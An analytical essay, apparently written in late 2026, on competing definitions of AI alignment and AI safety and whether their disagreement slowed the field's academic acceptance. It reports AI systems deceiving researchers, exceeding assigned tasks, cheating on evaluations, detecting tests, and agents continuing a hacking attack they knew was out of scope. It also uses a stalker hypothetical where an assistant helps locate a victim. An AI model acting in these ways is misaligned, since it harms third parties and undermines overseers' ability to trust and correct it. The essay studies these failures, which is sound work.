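| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It may be too literal, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may intend something irrational or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour suggests I prefer | People make choices that hurt them, and some want to hurt others |
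| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | Rational, informed people can still have cruel aims |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Stealing may be in my interest, but that doesn't entitle me to steal |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | People disagree about values and about who should choose them |

Gabriel prefers aligning AI with moral principles, because they can combine the other options. For example, an AI could follow a person's directions, but only within limits that protect other people. He thinks developers need a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept, and that they don't have to discover the true moral theory first.

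Großmann (2026) objects in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a later version of this proposal replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. That is true, but it may still be progress, since people who disagree about values often accept the same election rules.

Others have tried to make the targets more exact. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to turn into something researchers can observe or count. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, except those that are only a means to something else. Researchers could then ask people which criteria they used in particular choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence rather than as the goal. People form preferences from their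 values, norms and reasons, so an AI can learn about these from what people prefer.

### Behaviour, outcomes and society

*AI Alignment*, a widely used survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), defines the aim of alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. It divides this aim into four objectives: robustness (the system keeps working in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), interpretability (people can understand how it reaches its outputs), controllability (people can direct and correct it) and ethicality (it respects moral norms).

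The four objectives are a useful guide to what researchers work on, but they are only loosely related. Christiano would call an AI with perfect motives aligned even if it were impossible to understand, but it would not meet the survey's standard. Interpretability and controllability seem to be included because they help people check and correct an AI, not because they are part of having the right goals.

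The *Singapore Consensus* explains that much current research deals only with behaviour because scientists largely don't know whether today's AI systems have coherent goals or values, or what these might be. In practice, many researchers therefore work with the definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Großmann reports that recent definitions by OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR similarly count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not it does harm.

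Definitions by outcome, by contrast, count the harm. Großmann objects that they rely on hindsight. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If transformers went on to do severe damage to society, the AI would count as misaligned, even though it did what its users wanted and nobody could have foreseen the result. Negligence law avoids this problem by judging people on what they could have known when they acted. The objection is strong against definitions based on actual outcomes, but it would not apply to a definition based on the harm one could reasonably expect.

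Großmann favours a 2026 proposal by McKinlay and others to treat value alignment as an ongoing process between people and AI agents. The proposal allows for values that change over time, but a company can't test a model for alignment in this sense before releasing it.

Another question is how many people an AI should be aligned with. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that researchers have tended to consider a single operator, and argues that alignment with a whole society raises new problems, such as how to act when people are uncertain about morality. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) borrows from economics, where a "principal" delegates a task to an "agent" whose aims or information may differ. It treats value alignment as a class of problems that arise from such delegation, rather than a single one.

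Jha and colleagues sort the field's many definitions into three ideals, which they call task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance. An AI is reliable if it does its tasks as people want, and judicious if it doesn't create or worsen undesirable trends in society. Researchers concerned with takeover avoidance worry about future systems that pursue harmful goals of their own and resist human control.

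The table compares these definitions on four questions. Some of the entries are inferences from the wording.

| Definition | Aligned with whom? | With what? | Judged by | Does competence count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2018) | The operator | What the operator wants | Motive | No |
| Christiano's funding note | Humanity | Human interests | Outcome | Yes |
| Gabriel's preferred option | An individual or society | Moral principles | Behaviour | Partly |
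| Ji and colleagues | People in general | Intentions and values | Goals and behaviour | Partly, through robustness |
| *Singapore Consensus*, working definition | Developers or operators | Their intentions | Behaviour | Yes |
| Task reliability | Developers and users | The task | Behaviour | Yes |
| Social judiciousness | Society | A moral or social standard | Outcome | Yes |
| Takeover avoidance | Humanity | Goals that don't lead to a takeover | Goals | No |

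Jha and colleagues argue that the three ideals can conflict. A recommendation system that gets people to click on more links may do exactly what its developers want and still be addictive. Reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, should make a model more reliable and help limit misinformation. But it would also make the model more competent, and people worried about an AI takeover may object to that without specific safeguards, because a system that knows more about its situation could be better at deceiving its overseers.

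Jha and colleagues go too far when they conclude from such conflicts that no single ideal can unify the three. A drug can be good for the heart and bad for the liver, but doctors still have one concept of health that includes both. Jha and colleagues also don't know how often the conflicts occur, and they leave it to future experiments to test how reducing hallucinations affects a model's ability to scheme. They accept that some measures, such as filtering the training data, may help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of task reliability.

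### A request that harms someone else

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to find a former partner's new address. The assistant works it out from photographs and public records, and the user goes there and harasses them. The assistant understood the request, carried it out well and had no hidden aims. Was it aligned?

The AI that helped the stalker was aligned with its user under Christiano's 2018 definition, but it may have been misaligned with the company that runs it, if the company doesn't want to help stalkers. Readers therefore have to know who the operator is before they can use the definition to decide whether the AI was aligned.

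Four of Gabriel's targets concern what the user wants. The assistant followed the user's instructions, intentions and revealed preferences. It also followed their informed preferences if they would still have wanted the address after calm reflection. Whether it served the user's interests depends on whether the harassment was bad for the user, who might go to prison for it. Only alignment with suitable values clearly protects the former partner. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others, and an assistant aligned with that principle would have refused to give the address.

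By the standards in Ji and colleagues' survey, the result is mixed, because the assistant served a human intention but acted unethically. The survey also distinguishes the risk of human misuse from the risk of misalignment. By the ideals that Jha and colleagues describe, the assistant succeeded at task reliability but failed at social judiciousness. The case has little to do with takeover avoidance, another of those ideals, because the assistant had no plan of its own.

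If outcomes determine whether an assistant is aligned, this one was misaligned because someone suffered. But the same behavior would have counted as aligned if the former partner had happened to move again that morning and the user had found an empty flat.

The choice of definition affects what people try to fix. Someone who sees the case as misuse will want to ban the user or call the police, and someone who sees it as misalignment will want to retrain the model to refuse. A company can do both without settling the definition, but it still has to decide whose wishes count, because a model that refuses is less aligned with the user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user's preferences and well-being or other people's too.

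### Is "alignment" an empty word?

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word with no fixed meaning that different groups define in their own ways. They found researchers writing about aligning AI with people's standards, wants, motives, goals, expectations or norms of communication, among other things. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values when nobody specifies which values or whose values they are.

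Their main concern is power. To train a language model, a company needs people to rate the model's answers, and somebody has to tell the raters what to look for. A vague word can hide that somebody chose those criteria. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) similarly argues that "alignment" suggests something morally rich, but that researchers usually replace it with something much narrower, such as a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer.

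Kirk and colleagues suggest that anyone who collects such ratings should answer two questions, but they don't propose a definition of their own. The first question is whether raters should judge something broad, such as which answer is better, or a specific trait, such as honesty. The second is whether raters should follow a detailed definition or use their own understanding. A company that wants to enforce one policy on hate speech needs detailed guidelines and should treat disagreement among raters as error. A researcher who wants to know how people differ over what is hateful should leave the term undefined and treat the disagreement as the result.

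One reply is that researchers can communicate well enough without a common meaning of "alignment". *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that the exact meaning varies but that researchers often share more specific terms, such as robustness and interpretability. Jha and colleagues go further and recommend using qualified terms, such as "preference alignment", for whatever a given experiment tests. Feldman similarly advises putting an adjective in front of "complexity".

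Calling the word "empty" also seems wrong. It has too many meanings, and most of its definitions give a fairly clear answer about the stalker's assistant once one specifies whom the AI should be aligned with. The complaint about power is harder to answer, because a precise definition still favours someone, although it makes the choice of whom to favour visible.

### What belongs to AI safety?

Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad view, the Safety Conception, on which a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They contrast this with two narrower views they find in practice. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field is mainly or only about disasters that future systems might cause. On the Engineering Conception, the field is a branch of safety engineering,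 which would exclude philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each view by how well it explains what existing research has in common, and by how much harm the field would prevent if people adopted that view. They point out that most technical work consists of experiments on current models and has no special connection to catastrophes. The same causes can also produce both small and large harms. For example, a language model can write hate speech and give instructions for making a bomb because its training data contained both.

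One worry is that a broader field would neglect the worst dangers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. But their argument assumes that researchers in a broader field would choose the projects that prevent the most harm. Funding and fashion also influence what researchers choose, and a narrow definition might protect work on unlikely disasters that would otherwise get little attention.

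The broad view has practical consequences that some researchers reject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people who study social harms and people who study catastrophes to publish in the same places, and think AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams. Jha and colleagues, however, want conferences to have separate tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment research, because the work requires different expertise.

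*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) narrows AI safety in another way, defining it as a system's ability to avoid causing *unintended* harm. Under this definition, the stalker's assistant would not be a safety problem for the user, who intended the harm, but it might be one for the company.

### Counting failures instead

Much research goes ahead without any of these disputes being settled, because researchers can agree that a particular behaviour is bad and measure how often it happens. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten such behaviours:

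- **Sycophancy:** giving in to a user's mistaken belief.
- **Jailbreaks:** complying with a harmful request that the user has disguised.
- **Prompt injection:** obeying instructions hidden in a document or other data.
- **Power seeking:** taking harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage.
- **Deception:** stating something the model has internally marked as false, when under pressure.
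- **Hallucination:** making claims that a given source doesn't support.
- **Social bias:** letting a person's demographic group determine the content.
- **Privacy violation:** revealing or using personal information inappropriately.
- **Reward hacking:** exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants.
- **Concealing uncertainty:** answering confidently without knowing.

For each failure, five AI agents looked for ways to retrain a small language model. An agent would propose a method, train the model for about half an hour, receive a score and post the result for the other agents to build on. This went on for up to 48 hours. The score came from three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests. For each benchmark, the team calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method had closed:

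closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The team combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another, the ordinary average is 26% but the geometric mean is 10%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero overall.

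The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and also worked on larger models. They did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

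The choice of failures was not neutral, even though nobody had to define alignment to make it. A jailbroken model does what its user asks, so counting this as an alignment failure puts the wishes of developers or society above the user's. Hallucination would not count as an alignment failure under Christiano's 2018 definition if the model was simply mistaken. The list also includes both social bias and power seeking, which fits the broad view of AI safety better than the view focused on catastrophic risk.

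Companies also act on evidence of specific failures. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites reports that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

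These are failures under several definitions of alignment, which probably made the decision easier. A model that deceives its developers is misaligned whether one judges by the developers' intentions or by most people's values. But OpenAI set its own standard, and another company could set a different one.

### Do the measures agree?

If a benchmark measures sycophancy, a model that improves on it should also improve on other tests of the same failure. Chen and colleagues found that this often doesn't happen when researchers train against a single benchmark. The improvement carried over to new tests only when the agents had to do well on several different benchmarks. A score on a single benchmark evidently reflects that benchmark's peculiarities as well as the failure.

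Agreement was better with several benchmarks. The team also used Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. As benchmark scores rose, the audit results tended to improve too, though there were exceptions. In a further experiment, the team accepted only unusual training methods. These did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the benchmarks, but in the audit they were much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Someone trying to reduce sycophancy could therefore choose a different method depending on whether they used the benchmarks or the audit.

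A model can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. One that refused every request would never comply with a harmful one, so it would get a perfect jailbreak score but be useless. For larger models, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that increased refusals of harmless requests.

They also rejected methods that made models more likely to detect that they were being tested. Großmann describes a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and others in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A high score may therefore partly reflect how well a model detects tests, and may not predict how it will respond to an ordinary user.

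Models sometimes cheat on tests of ability, and a model that exploits a flaw in a difficult task may appear to have a skill it lacks. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in all its capability evaluations. Someone measuring skill would treat the cheating as an error to remove, but an alignment researcher would treat it as the result.

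Measures of different failures need not agree. A model can be honest but careless with private data, just as a process can score high on one feature of complexity and low on another. This becomes a problem when someone wants a single verdict. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had an agent work on all ten failures together in an early version of one of Anthropic's models, and they rejected any method that made any of the failures significantly worse. With this rule, researchers can identify clear improvements without weighing honesty against privacy. But they can't use it to rank two models when one is more honest and the other protects privacy better, and a company choosing between them needs some view of which matters more.

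Models that behave well individually also don't necessarily behave well in groups. Großmann cites a 2026 study in which Shen and others examined models trained to follow ethical principles written by Anthropic. When the models worked together as an organisation, they met business goals better than single models did but followed the principles less well.

Lists of failures are least helpful for behaviour that nobody has thought to test. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures have no benchmarks, so their agents would have nothing to improve. A general definition can still cover such failures. In 2026 METR investigated AI agents that had taken part in a hacking attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". METR could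 call this misalignment, whether or not a benchmark existed, because the agents had knowingly gone beyond what people intended.

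## Has disagreement over alignment held back AI safety's acceptance?

AI safety researchers are about as divided over "alignment" as complexity scientists are over "complexity". Even so, by late 2026 they had well-funded employers, government institutes and a regular conference track. They had much less of what universities usually provide, such as degree programs and journals.

### Signs of a discipline in late 2026

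Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, so conference programmes are a good place to look for acceptance of AI safety. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) announced a special track on AI alignment for its conference in February and March 2025, and has kept it since. AAAI says alignment will be one of three technical tracks at its next conference, in Montréal in February 2027.

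AAAI (2026) states in its 2027 call for papers that reviewers will ask whether a paper is relevant to alignment and engages with the field's literature. The call describes alignment only loosely, as making the goals and actions of AI systems fit human values. Authors can choose from 21 keywords, ranging from prompt injection to effects on whole societies, or "other".

The track's papers vary widely. In the proceedings of the January 2026 conference, alignment fills one of 48 issues, and AAAI's table of contents lists at least 97 papers in that issue. Some are about deception, or about how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. Others measure how well models perceive colours or write Chinese essays. Christiano's definition would exclude most of the second group, but the organisers evidently filled the track without needing a strict definition.

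The three other leading conferences give the field less prominence:

- **NeurIPS 2026.** NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* has 21 topics, none of which mentions safety or alignment. The closest is "Socio-technical aspects of AI".
- **ICML 2026.** ICML has ten topics. Safety is the last of seven examples under "trustworthy machine learning".
- **ICLR 2027.** ICLR has 20 topics and puts safety between fairness and privacy under "societal considerations".

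The organisers describe all these lists as incomplete, and researchers do present safety work at these conferences. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They classed 6,442 as research on AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only their safety keywords, or 2.8% of all the papers collected.

The size of the field depends heavily on what counts as safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares its own classification with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that appear in both. The two agree on 81.1% of the papers Roytburg and Miller labelled ethics, but on only 27.3% of those they labelled safety. Most of the remaining 72.7% were classed as reliability or general machine learning. By the narrower standard, about 680 of the shared papers are safety research, compared with 1,882 by the broader one. The lack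 of an agreed boundary therefore does at least one measurable harm, since nobody can say how big the field is to within a factor of two.

A peer-reviewed journal for alignment research is only now taking shape. In *An Alignment Journal*, its founders promise fast reviews, and pay and public credit for reviewers. In a later post, they argue that workshops don't give researchers the formal publications they need for a career, and that feedback on internet forums is very uneven. One reader objected to the name, arguing that much of what the founders want to publish is theoretical work on AI safety that isn't about alignment. The reader wanted the journal to make room for more kinds of work.

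Degrees are even less developed. The *AI Evaluation Programme* is presented by its organisers as a first step towards making AI evaluation and safety a formal academic discipline, and as the foundation for "the first MSc in the field". *The world's first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation* says it consists of 150 hours of work for 40 participants between February and May 2026. Two new master's degrees are in neighbouring subjects rather than AI safety itself. The University of Oxford's *DPIR and Faculty of Law launch new MSc* reports that Oxford expects its first students in law, governance and AI in 2027–28, and Lee and Singleton's *Imperial launches UK's first master's degree* describes a degree that combines AI with economics and policy.

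Much of the training in AI safety takes place outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published around the end of 2025, reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, had grown roughly twentyfold in three years. MATS was by then almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Some safety researchers are professors, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for the subject at Berkeley in 2016, but most of these professors work in computer science departments. Nobody seems to have published a count of academic posts in AI safety.

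AI safety does best on outside recognition. Britain has an AI Security Institute, and the United States has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose head of safety is Paul Christiano, according to Transformer. Companies and non-profits also hire safety researchers. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy and Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The European Commission spent about half as much on complexity science over 11 years.

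### Why mainstream researchers resisted

The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that, until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work internally, compared their suspicion to the suspicion people feel toward "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". These attitudes had begun to change, and Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" among students.

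Many of the objections are to speculation about the distant future. Early work on alignment came from people like Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worried that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity. Critics reply that focusing on these scenarios takes money and attention away from people AI is harming now. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also fear that presenting AI safety as the study of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster, will exclude researchers who want safe AI for other reasons. They expect people who doubt that such disasters will happen to resist safety measures in general.

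To show that the field is broader than this, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They searched two databases in November 2023, added papers they found through 11 influential works, and sorted the results by the kind of risk each addressed. The most common risk was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The least common of the eight categories was undesirable behaviour, which covers questions like whether an AI would let people correct it.

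Their method favoured this result. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so they were bound to find many papers on robustness. As they acknowledge, they left out forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and they included preprints only if other influential works led to them. Research on existential risk often appears on those forums and in preprints. The review shows that much safety research fits easily into ordinary engineering, but it can't show what is typical of people who call themselves AI safety researchers.

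Other critics think the evidence is weak. Transformer quotes a team who compared research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, to experiments 50 years ago that tried to teach apes language. The ape researchers had seen what they hoped to see, and the team warned that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected dangerous AI might similarly over-interpret their results. The team took the risk seriously and wanted better experiments, which is more useful than calling the whole subject fringe.

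The field's publishing habits add to the distrust. Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave three main reasons for avoiding the usual conferences: the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers who ignore their conferences end up reinventing their methods. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, defends the habit because even the fastest conferences take about three months. His objection applies to machine learning in general, where most people now read important papers online long before a conference accepts them.

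The field's social and financial ties also matter. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace many of its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They studied four places where community-building and research reinforce each other: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. An abstract for a talk by Ahmed at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, adds that members of this community have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, which keeps them influential in debates about AI. On this account, the field's acceptance comes partly from where its members work and partly from how convincing others find their research.

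Such ties justify closer scrutiny of a result, but they don't make it wrong. They are also hard to avoid. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field turned to donors who were already worried about AI.

### How often is the definition the complaint?

Some critics object to the lack of an agreed definition of alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) states that "value alignment" has no agreed meaning, and collects similar complaints from others. Lindström and others find the research vague and inconsistent, with no clear guidelines for deciding which behaviour is acceptable. Khlaaf argued in 2023 that the confusion had led to contradictory approaches, which mix up safety properties with a system's requirements. For example, a chatbot that answers every question as its designers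 intended meets its requirements, but may still be unsafe.

Khlaaf's complaint is the most serious of these because it identifies a technical mistake that unclear terms can cause. Before safety engineers in other industries can test a system, they have to state which harms it must avoid. But one could correct the mistake by specifying the harms for each system, without agreeing on what alignment means in general.

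Nobody has counted how often critics raise each objection. Transformer's article, which draws on interviews with academics and safety researchers, reports complaints about insularity, speculation, peer review, funding and corporate secrecy, but quotes nobody who complains that alignment has no definition. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make nearly the opposite complaint. They think many people already associate AI safety with a definite subject, existential risk, and that this subject is too narrow. These sources suggest that people who write about values and ethics regularly complain about the lack of a definition, but that it is a minor complaint among machine-learning researchers.

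### The split between safety and ethics

Disagreement over alignment could do more harm by dividing people who might otherwise work together. Roytburg and Miller write that AI safety researchers see alignment as a problem of control, while AI ethics researchers see it as a problem of justice and ask whose interests a system serves. To measure how divided the two groups are, they looked at who writes papers with whom. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, had a language model remove irrelevant papers, and gave each author a score based on the keywords in their work.

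Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the category labels at random 1,000 times and did not get divisions like this. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the groups.

The division is real but probably less sharp than it appears from these figures. By the same keywords, 51% of authors in this network had done work that was neither purely safety nor purely ethics. Because the two classifications of safety papers agree poorly, different keywords could also produce a different map.

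The study can't show that the meaning of "alignment" caused the split, because the two groups also differ in training, methods and funders. Roytburg and Miller emphasise two other disputes. Ethics researchers think safety researchers distract people from present harms, and engineers find ethics researchers' calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" too vague to build into a system. So the field criticised here for unclear terms is ethics, which still has its own well-established conferences.

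A common definition might not bring the groups together. Jha and colleagues trace the conflicts between ideals of alignment to different expectations about which threats AI poses, and to different moral priorities. Someone who expects an AI takeover and someone who worries mainly about biased hiring software could adopt the same definition and still disagree about what to fund.

### Does alignment research lack a paradigm?

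People in the field often call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", borrowing Kuhn's idea that mature sciences are built around model achievements. Some evidence supports this view. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts, who were more divided on many important questions than outsiders might suppose. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to this than expected. In a series of posts that began in 2023, Nora Ammann asked what counts as evidence in alignment research and how to measure its progress, which researchers in a settled field rarely need to ask.

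*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes turning Ammann's ideas into enforceable rules, such as requiring researchers to register their plans before running an experiment and to keep their claims in proportion to their evidence. These rules would address the complaint about weak evidence better than a definition would. They would not supply a paradigm, because two groups can register their experiments and still disagree about which experiments matter.

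On the other side, much current research looks like what Kuhn called normal science. Anthropic's fellowship programme gives newcomers projects that one or two people can finish in four months with $15,000 of computing a month. The projects belong to recognised types, such as "AI control", in which researchers try to keep a system harmless even if it works against them, and "model organisms", in which they create a misaligned model to study it. Newcomers can read earlier papers of each type and apply the same methods to a new case, as physics students do with pendulum problems.

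But it is unclear how far the results apply. A safeguard that works on today's models might fail on a much more capable one, and a model that researchers have trained to deceive may not resemble one that learned deception by itself. Alignment research seems to have several small paradigms for studying current models, but no agreed way to extend their results to future ones.

The lack of an overall paradigm matters little for getting papers accepted, since a reviewer can judge a defence against jailbreaks by how well it works. It may matter more for choosing what to study. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, is the attempt to work out what is going on inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of funders connected with them. If researchers can't agree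 on what counts as progress, funders have more influence over which ideas spread.

Settling on a paradigm too early also has risks. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research* describes AI safety as a young science that began with deep and speculative questions, but where applied work has a growing role because industry and governments want results soon. The founders of the alignment journal likewise think existing publications neglect foundational research. If they are right, the field could win acceptance by doing work that machine-learning reviewers already know how to judge, while its original questions remain unanswered.

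### TASTE: do safety researchers agree on good research?

People can agree on what good work looks like without being able to define their subject, so it is useful to test for that agreement directly. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* while building a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals. They had a model write 135 proposals for safety experiments and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them rated each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

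Before discussion, when one researcher preferred proposal A to proposal B, another shared this preference only 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Discussion did not help overall, and agreement with researchers from the other pair was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only when the first researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

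For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and used that researcher's preference as the label. To estimate how often other experts would agree with the label, they took one score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first. If the label favoured A, and the others gave A a 4 and B a 3, that counted as a match. The match rate was 77%. It was 83% on a more conventional measure, which used pairs where the same second researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 of these. The best AI model matched 60% of the labels.

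The 77% agreement rate therefore applies to cases that Baig and colleagues selected because one expert saw a clear difference. It shows that safety researchers have some shared sense of what makes a proposal much better or worse, but the 53% figure suggests that they agree less often about proposals in general.

The low agreement may be due as much to the task as to the field. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement calculated that each researcher had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. Experts in established fields also disagree about quality. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have differed on about a third. The two experiments are too different to compare directly, but a mature field can evidently function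 despite a lot of disagreement among its reviewers. But all ten researchers in TASTE came from two closely connected organisations, so researchers from across the whole field might agree even less.

The reasons for disagreement are more informative than the percentages. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
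| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

The meaning of "alignment" isn't on the list. It could fall under "importance" or "other", and the researchers didn't need to define the word to rate an experiment. But when these ten people disagreed about alignment research, the two most common causes were different views of what would work and what was worth doing, which together made up 44% of the total.

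### Comparison with complexity science

| | Complexity science | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | No agreed definition of complexity | No agreed definition of alignment |
| Method | Mathematical models and simulation, shared with other fields | Mostly experiments on AI models, shared with machine learning |
| Practical demand | Scattered across many problems | Companies and governments want AI systems that behave safely |
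| Employers outside universities | Few that hire for it by name | AI companies, non-profits, government institutes |
| Absorption | Members and ideas return to many home disciplines | Largely into one field, machine learning, and into AI companies |

AI safety and complexity science are most alike in their concepts and methods. Both adopted a word that many groups could use, and both took most of their tools from other fields. If concepts and methods decided whether a field succeeds, AI safety should have had as much trouble creating careers as complexity science did.

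AI safety has had less trouble gaining acceptance than complexity science because companies need its help. A company whose model deceives users or helps criminals can lose customers and may have to delay a product, so it has a reason to hire people who can prevent this, whether or not they agree on a definition of alignment. No company had a comparable need for a general science of complexity. Complexity scientists at the Santa Fe Institute usually had to return to a university department for a permanent job, while a safety researcher can move between companies, non-profits and government.

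Demand of this kind gives safety researchers well-paid careers at AI companies, but it limits their autonomy, which sociologists regard as central to a discipline. Their employers can decide what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and blog posts before publication, and that this affected which projects people took on. Another former researcher at the company said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its risks.

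Complexity science lost much of its reason to exist as a separate field when other disciplines took over its ideas. Many AI safety researchers would be delighted if every machine-learning engineer took over theirs, because they want to prevent harm and don't need a separate department to do it. But engineers may adopt only the parts that help sell products, such as reducing hallucinations, and leave out work on risks that customers haven't noticed yet.

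The comparison also fails because an AI company can't avoid taking a side on whose wishes count. It has to train its model to respond in some way when a stalker asks for someone's address, whereas a complexity scientist can simply add an adjective to specify which kind of complexity they mean. Disagreement over alignment can therefore matter a great deal to the public even if it hardly affects researchers' careers.

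### Could anyone isolate the effect of the definition?

No published study seems to isolate how the lack of an agreed definition of alignment affected AI safety's acceptance, but the timing suggests the effect was small. Researchers had more definitions of alignment in 2026 than in 2016, yet the subject went from the fringe to a track at a major conference during those years. Language models also became products with hundreds of millions of users in that time, which gave people a much more obvious reason to care about safety. Clearer terms might still have brought acceptance sooner.

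Researchers could test this directly with fairly little effort by sending machine-learning reviewers two versions of the same paper, one that presents the work as "alignment" and one that names the specific failure it addresses, such as sycophancy. If the first version got lower scores, the word would be hurting the field's acceptance. A third version could define "alignment" exactly in its first paragraph, to separate the effect of the word's vagueness from that of its association with existential risk. ICLR keeps even rejected submissions and their reviews public, so researchers could also count how many reviewers of rejected safety papers complain about unclear terms and how many about weak experiments.
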